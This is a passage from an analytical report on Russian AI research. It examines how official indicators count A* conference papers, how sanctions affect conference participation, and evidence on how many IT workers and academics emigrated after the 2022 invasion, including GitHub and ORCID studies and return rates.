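The Ministry of Economic Development sets the rules for the official AI indicators. It set the first methods in July 2021 and amended them that October (Ministry of Economic Development, 2021). Order No. 53 of 3 February 2025 sets the method for an indicator that counts papers by Russian authors at A* conferences on AI together with articles in first-quartile journals of the "White List".

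The White List is Russia's register of recognised journals. The state came to depend on it after Russia lost access to Scopus and Web of Science, the two databases that most countries use to assess research. In a January 2025 letter, the Ministry of Science and Higher Education gave this loss as the reason for a November 2024 government decree that rewrote several rules. HSE's researchers evidently still have a source of Scopus data.

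The federal project of 2021 had separate targets for conference papers and journal articles. This indicator adds them together, so institutions have a reason to produce whichever is easier. For many Russian groups that is probably the journal article, which requires no visa, trip abroad or conference fee paid from a Russian bank. The indicator also counts every publication equally, regardless of its influence. Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko said the goal of 450 by 2030 covered only conference papers. It will be much easier to reach if officials measure it with this indicator.

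The count also depends on which conferences qualify. St Petersburg Polytechnic University gives its staff a list of 61 conferences under the title of order No. 53, but does not say whether the list comes from the order. The list extends far beyond AI to cryptography, databases and chip design. It also includes CIKM and IROS, which ICORE's 2023 edition placed in class A, one step below A*. A university that used this list would report many more "A* papers" than HSE would find at its ten conferences.

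The Ministry of Science and Higher Education has used still other rules. Its 2021 list, since repealed, followed the 2020 edition of the ranking. According to Akoev's *Scientometric Indicators in the Programme*, officials chose to count A* papers fractionally for Priority 2030, the state's main grant programme for developing universities. A 2023 ministry order, posted by Novosibirsk State Technical University, counts papers from both A and A* conferences, but only those in the main conference programme. A workshop paper by Skoltech, AIRI and ETH Zurich might therefore earn Skoltech a third of a point under fractional counting and nothing under the 2023 order, while Skoltech's press office could count it as a whole A* paper.

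Full counting encourages institutions to get their name onto as many papers as possible, such as by giving a part-time post to someone who already publishes well. Fractional counting removes most of that incentive, but it also makes a paper with a strong foreign partner count for less than one written at home, which is a bad side effect for a country already losing foreign partners.

### Sanctions and conference rules

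The Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped found Skoltech in 2011 and ended the partnership on 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion began. The US Treasury blocked Sber in April 2022, which froze its assets under US jurisdiction and barred Americans from dealing with it. The State Department did the same to Skoltech that August, two years before AIRI was blocked. The Commerce Department had already put MIPT on a list of military end users in November 2021, which restricts exports of American technology to it.

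Many of the leading conferences have American organisers, so these measures also affect conference papers, although they were not aimed at them. In March 2026 the foundation behind NeurIPS announced that it could not handle submissions from sanctioned institutions. Its first notice referred to a broad set of US lists that included many Chinese companies. After an outcry in China, the foundation limited the rule to the Treasury's main list of blocked organisations. The rule then no longer applied to most of the Chinese companies, but it still applied to Skoltech, Sber and AIRI.

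A researcher with two employers can leave the sanctioned one off a paper, and the "AXXX" on the CADENA paper may be a variant of this. If the other employer is Russian, the paper still counts for Russia, but not for AIRI or Skoltech. From 2026 on, these institutions' paper counts may therefore fall faster than their research output. When authors move abroad and change their affiliation, however, the paper no longer counts for Russia at all.

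### Partners abroad

Some Western researchers still co-author papers with Russian labs. In 2025 Yandex Research published with scientists at ETH Zurich and at Red Hat AI, part of an American software company, as well as at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi.

HSE University is building ties elsewhere. Two of its researchers, Alexey Naumov and Sergey Samsonov, helped organise a conference on statistical AI in the Chinese resort of Sanya in August 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Scientific Expedition to Hainan* (2026). Vedomosti's *HSE University Launches 11 Research Projects* (2026) reported that the university chose 11 joint projects that autumn with scientists from Brazil, South Africa, China, India and Oman. The projects are in all fields, not just AI, and six received less money than requested.

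Revyakin's *S&T Collaboration between BRICS Countries* also reports that papers written jointly by scientists in different BRICS countries rose from 7,656 in 2015 to 38,380 in 2024, an increase of 401%, while papers with the rest of the world grew by 126%. These figures cover papers in every science and from all ten members, including those with no Russian co-author, so they can't show how far China and the Gulf have replaced the West as partners for Russian AI researchers. Measuring that would require checking the co-authors of the 560 papers year by year.

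## Who left after the invasion of Ukraine, and what did AI research lose?

Nobody appears to have counted the AI researchers who left Russia after February 2022. People often quote counts of IT workers or of academics in all fields as if they described AI, although AI researchers are a small part of both groups. Even the total number of emigrants is uncertain. Most estimates are between 500,000 and a million, according to *Russian Emigration Patterns during the Russia-Ukraine War*, a memo on Stanford University's website.

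### IT workers

In March 2022, four weeks into the war, Sergei Plugotarenko, head of the Russian Association for Electronic Communications, a trade group, told parliament that 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had already left, by the industry's estimate. That December the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, put the loss at about 10% of IT workers, or 100,000 people.

The best evidence comes from GitHub, the largest website for sharing open-source software. *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022) started from a February 2021 census of active developers, defined as those who had made at least 100 "commits", or code contributions, to public projects in the previous two years. Of these developers, 15,543 listed a location in Russia on their profiles. Wachs checked the same profiles again on 22 June and 8 November 2022, and did the same for ten countries in the region that were not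 directly involved in the war.

| Status in November 2022 | Russia | Ten comparison countries |
|---|---|---|
| Listed a new country | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Removed the location or gave an invalid one | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| Deleted the profile | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| All three | 27.8% | 7.8% |

The press reported this as a loss of "11% to 28%" of Russian developers. The upper figure includes everyone who hid their location or closed their account, as if all of them had emigrated. Because some developers move in normal times too, the rates for the comparison countries should be subtracted, which leaves 8% to 20%. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end.

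The first snapshot dates from a year before the invasion, so some of the moves may have been unrelated to it. The two later snapshots, from June and November, avoid this problem. Between them, the share listing a new country rose by 3.7 percentage points in Russia and 0.5 points in the comparison countries. Russia announced its mobilisation in September.

GitHub does not check locations. A freelancer in Moscow might claim to live in Belgrade to keep foreign clients, and someone who has moved to Belgrade might never update the profile. The census could place only about half of all active developers in the first place, and many IT workers never publish code at all. Nor does a new address always mean a new employer. About 15% of Russian emigrants still worked for Russian organisations, according to Kamalov and Sergeeva (2024), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*

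The leavers had been more productive than the developers who still listed a Russian location. They averaged 418 commits in 2019 and 2020, against 301, though the medians were closer (204 and 171). They also had more collaborators, 3.6 on average against 1.4. To see how much the leavers had held the community together, Wachs linked all Russian developers who had worked on the same project and measured how fragmented the resulting network was:

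$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

Here N is the number of developers and p is the share of them in each cluster, a group whose members are connected directly or through others. H is 0 if everyone is in one cluster and 1 if nobody is connected to anyone. Wachs removed the leavers from the network and calculated H, then did the same for 1,000 random groups of the same size drawn from all the developers. Losing the leavers fragmented the network more than the average random loss did, by 5.6 standard deviations. Some of this difference is almost inevitable, because removing people with many collaborators breaks more connections. Comparing the leavers with equally well-connected developers who stayed would have been a harder test.

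Most important for research, the developers who left made up 11% of the group but had a fifth of its collaborative ties with people abroad.

### Academics

In August 2023 Novaya Gazeta Europe, a newspaper run by Russian journalists in exile, published an analysis of staff lists from ten leading universities in Moscow and St Petersburg. Its reporters compared archived lists from the day of the invasion with current ones and found that about 8,600 names had disappeared. The reporters narrowed these to 2,300 academics, then searched social media and scientific databases to find out where each person had gone.

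They confirmed that 270 had left Russia, 195 of them Russians and 75 foreigners. HSE University lost 160 and Skoltech 32. The total is a minimum, since the search missed people with no trace online and excluded those who had moved abroad but kept their Russian jobs. The other 2,000 or so academics may have retired, changed employers or emigrated unnoticed.

A few months later the newspaper tried a broader method. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* used ORCID, an international register in which researchers record their own jobs. It reached its headline of at least 2,500 departures in three steps:

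1. More than 600 researchers had replaced a Russian workplace with a foreign one since 2022.
2. People often take up to a year to update their records, so the reporters raised this number to about 1,600.
3. They added 900 people who had recorded the end of a Russian job, listed a new country without an employer, or deleted their Russian employment.

Only the 600 are fully documented. The second step is an extrapolation, and some of the 900 may still be in Russia. But the true total is likely to exceed 2,500, because many academics have no ORCID record. At HSE and MIPT, only 20% to 30% of staff have one.

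The article also gives a figure that rose from 10% before the war to 30% in 2022. This is almost certainly the share of job changes that took a researcher abroad. Re: Russia's *Chronicles of Devastation* (2024) describes it instead as the share of registered scientists who moved to foreign institutions each year. With 130,000 scientists registered in Russia, that would mean 39,000 people moved in 2022 alone.

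Re: Russia also gives each university's part of the losses: 10% for HSE, 4% for Skoltech, and 3% each for MIPT and ITMO. Four of the six universities and institutes that won AI research centres in 2021 thus account for a fifth of the departures, in all subjects together. If these percentages apply to the full 2,500, they can be compared with other counts:

| Researchers who left | HSE | Skoltech | MIPT |
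|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lists, August 2023 | 160 | 32 | no figure |
| ORCID, late 2023 | about 250 | about 100 | about 75 |
| Separate counts | about 255 of 855 | none found | at least 129 of 577 |

Mikhail Sokolov, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, looked at the 855 HSE employees who had received bonuses for publishing in foreign journals and found that about 30% had left the country. Many of them work in the humanities, where people tend to be more political.

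The most recent figure is for MIPT. In November 2026, T-invariant, an independent outlet covering Russian science, traced the researchers who had worked in five of the university's schools at the end of 2021. At least 129 (22%) had emigrated, according to BlackSeaNews' *A Quarter of Scientists at Sanctioned MIPT Have Gone Abroad* (2026). Another 158 had moved to other Russian institutions, and 250 were still at MIPT. The emigrants had a median of 1,090 citations, compared with 391 for the others. About 40% of those still at MIPT had published nothing indexed in Scopus since the start of 2024, compared with 12% of the emigrants.

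That last gap does not prove that the stronger researchers left. MIPT is under sanctions, and a former head of laboratory told T-invariant that publishing under its name had become much harder. Of the 250 who stayed, 28 now also list the "Moscow Center for Advanced Studies" as an affiliation. It has no website, and MIPT's documents allow it as a substitute name.

The count is also a poor measure of what AI research lost. Two schools, one for physics and one for biological and medical physics, account for 98 of the 129 emigrants. If the school that teaches computing was among the other three, it lost at most 31 people. According to Meduza's *Military research has isolated one of Russia's leading technical universities internationally* (2026), a version of T-invariant's article, MIPT used to train large numbers of students for the world's leading technology companies. A staff count misses any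 loss of graduates who went straight abroad.

Larger national estimates exist but are less reliable. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) reports that more than 5,500 scholars left Russia in 2023 alone, based on OpenAlex, an open database of publications. But it defines a departed scholar as someone with no Russian affiliation on any publication from 2014 onwards. Taken literally, this excludes everyone who was still publishing from Russia shortly before the invasion, so unless the definition is misstated, the 5,500 cannot be a count of people who left because of the war.

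Ding also cites a 2025 study by Lovakov, which found that Russia was losing about 0.8% of its active researchers a year, after subtracting arrivals. Of the 130,000 scientists in ORCID, that would be roughly 1,000 people a year, broadly in line with the newspaper's 2,500.

### AI researchers

Novaya Gazeta Europe's August 2023 article comes closest to counting the AI researchers who left. At least 27 of the people it traced were computer scientists. Some of them may not work on AI, and the figure excludes AIRI and all companies. The only other evidence is individual cases.

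Mikhail Burtsev's departure is the best documented. He wrote the Recurrent Memory Transformer paper with two others, and at MIPT he had led the laboratory behind DeepPavlov, an open-source toolkit for building chatbots. *Brain Drain From Putin's Russia Is Far From Over* (Laurent, 2024) reports that he signed a letter by Russian scientists condemning the war, left Russia in September 2022 and joined the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences. The institute had created ten three-year posts for physicists and mathematicians from Ukraine, Russia and Belarus.

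Burtsev kept working with earlier co-authors after he left. In 2024 he, Yuri Kuratov, Aydar Bulatov and others published BABILong, a test of how well language models find and combine facts in very long texts. Russia lost Burtsev's daily presence, his teaching and whatever he might have started there next, but it kept Kuratov's group at AIRI and some access to Burtsev.

HSE lost Dmitry Vetrov, who had built up its research group on Bayesian methods in deep learning, which estimate how uncertain a neural network's answers are. He is now a professor at Constructor University in Bremen. Almost a third of Skoltech's faculty resigned, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. The newspaper describes only one of these departures in detail, that of Yevhen Makedonsky, a Ukrainian-born mathematician who moved to the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Germany. He works on representation theory, a branch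 of algebra, rather than AI.

The largest group left through Yandex. In February 2024 its Dutch parent agreed to sell the Russian business for about $5.2 billion. The parent kept several ventures abroad with about 1,300 employees, mostly working on AI, while most of Yandex's 26,000 staff stayed with the Russian business. After completing the sale that summer, the parent renamed itself Nebius Group, and it now rents out computing power to AI developers. The 1,300 equal about 5% of the old workforce, but not all were engineers, and some had probably never worked in Russia.

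Arkady Volozh, who co-founded Yandex and runs Nebius, says he helped "thousands of engineers" leave. Laurent writes that the Kremlin apparently didn't nationalise Yandex outright because it feared further departures. If so, the engineers who stayed had some bargaining power because others had already left.

### Reasons and destinations

In surveys, emigrants most often say they left because of politics. Kamalov and Sergeeva's OutRush project has surveyed emigrants since March 2022. In its 2024 survey, 80% of IT workers said they had left because they disagreed with the government, and 37% cited the risk of being drafted, according to Meduza's *Less sadness, more frustration* (2025). These shares may be too high, because OutRush recruits partly through independent media and social networks. IT workers also make up 43% of its respondents. If that share applied to all emigrants, even a total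 of 500,000 would include 215,000 IT workers, twice the minister's figure.

Academics also cite professional reasons for leaving. One told Novaya Gazeta Europe that sanctions had made it harder to buy equipment, join international projects and publish. At HSE, political pressure began before the war. The university dismissed 28 people in 2020 and later fired the philosopher Ilya Inishev over posts supporting Ukraine.

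The two groups went to somewhat different places:

| | Main destinations |
|---|---|
| GitHub developers, November 2022 | United States 12%, Germany 9%, Georgia 7%, Netherlands 6%, Armenia 6% |
| Academics in ORCID, 2023 | Germany 15%, United States 11%, Israel 7% |
| MIPT researchers, 2026 | Germany 19%, United States 16%, United Kingdom 13%, Switzerland 12% |

A developer who works remotely can live in any country that lets Russians in, but a scientist needs an institution that will hire them. This affects how permanent the moves are, because researchers have tended to settle in countries that emigrants seldom leave. OutRush found that about half of the emigrants in Georgia and Turkey left those countries between 2023 and 2024, compared with about 1% of those in Germany and the United States.

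### How many came back

Reports that 15% to 45% of emigrants have returned combine two unrelated figures. The lower one is from an OutRush survey of 5,000 emigrants in 60 countries, in which just over 15% had gone back "either temporarily or permanently", according to The Moscow Times' *15% of Russians Who Fled War, Mobilization Have Returned* (2023). Kamalov and Sergeeva report that 16% of respondents returned between March and September 2022, and about 80% of them had emigrated again by the summer of 2023. About 3% of the sample had therefore returned in those months and stayed.

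The 45% figure comes from Finion, a Moscow relocation firm, and was reported by Bloomberg in May 2024. Finion appears not to have published its method. A relocation firm knows mostly about its own clients, and people who hire one in Moscow may be unusually likely to be planning a return. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's war-driven brain drain reverses* put the 45% in its headline and cited Kamalov and Sergeeva in support, although their essay warns against reading the numbers that way.

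Later estimates of how many emigrants returned are lower than 45%. In OutRush's next survey, about 8% of respondents said they had returned between the summers of 2023 and 2024. RANEPA, a state academy that trains Russian officials, found that 10% of those who left after the invasion were living in Russia again. OutRush probably misses some returnees, who have good reason to avoid a survey about emigration. But RANEPA has no obvious motive to understate returns, so a figure near 10% is more credible than 45%.

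None of these studies gives a separate return rate for AI researchers. Their rate may be lower than average, because returnees tend to be people who struggled abroad. Only 10% of returnees could afford a car, compared with 18% of those who stayed abroad. OutRush's sociologists say that IT workers and academics adapt more easily than others.

The state has offered IT workers exemptions from mobilisation and subsidised mortgages. In The Moscow Times' *Russia seeks to lure back wartime emigres but offers few incentives* (2024), Shadayev claimed that the state also discussed a "reverse relocation" programme in 2022 but dropped it because people were returning of their own accord.

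In January 2026 Kamalov presented results from five rounds of the survey, with about 21,000 participants, as described in CDDRL's *Do Incentives Matter When Politics Drive Emigration?* His team asked emigrants what would make them return. Draft exemptions made no difference to their answers. About 5% said they would return if the war ended, 15% if it ended and there was a political amnesty, and 40% if Russia democratised. People in science and IT were as reluctant as the rest to return without democracy. The questions were hypothetical and covered only people who had already left, so draft exemptions may still have persuaded others to stay.

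### Can newcomers replace the people who left?

In October 2026, Vedomosti& asked AIRI's director, Ivan Oseledets, how serious the brain drain was, and he replied that some people leave and always have. The Russian achievements he named in the same interview include Burtsev's work with Kuratov and Bulatov. That work was done in Russia, so the credit is fair, but it is also an example of the kind of research the country lost when Burtsev left, four years before the interview.

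Others in Russia are more worried. That same month, the parliamentary deputy Alexander Borodai called the departure of talented young people a big problem, Nakanune.RU reported. A dean at the government's Financial University called for a mechanism to prevent it, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the parliament's newspaper.

If Oseledets's rough estimate of tenfold growth in the number of specialists since 2021 is right, the departures are small compared with that growth, even if a fifth of the specialists of 2021 left. But at least nine in ten of today's specialists would have entered the field in the past five years. Many may be engineers who apply existing models, which people can learn to do quickly. Choosing research problems and supervising doctoral students take longer to learn, and the people who could teach these skills have the best offers from abroad.

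Publication figures suggest that research has not grown as fast as the workforce. If the number of Russian papers at the ten conferences in HSE's study had also grown tenfold between 2021 and 2025, at a steady rate, only about 25 of the 560 papers would date from 2021. That is fewer than the 33 A* papers that officials counted for 2019.

Wachs cites research on Germany, where the expulsion of academics under the Nazis and wartime deaths reduced universities' output for decades, while places that had lost only buildings recovered much sooner. AI research may recover faster from losing people, because the field is young, its methods are public and people in their twenties write many of its important papers. Kuratov's group at AIRI has carried on without Burtsev. Whether other groups have done as well depends largely on how many experienced researchers they kept, and no institution has published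 that figure.
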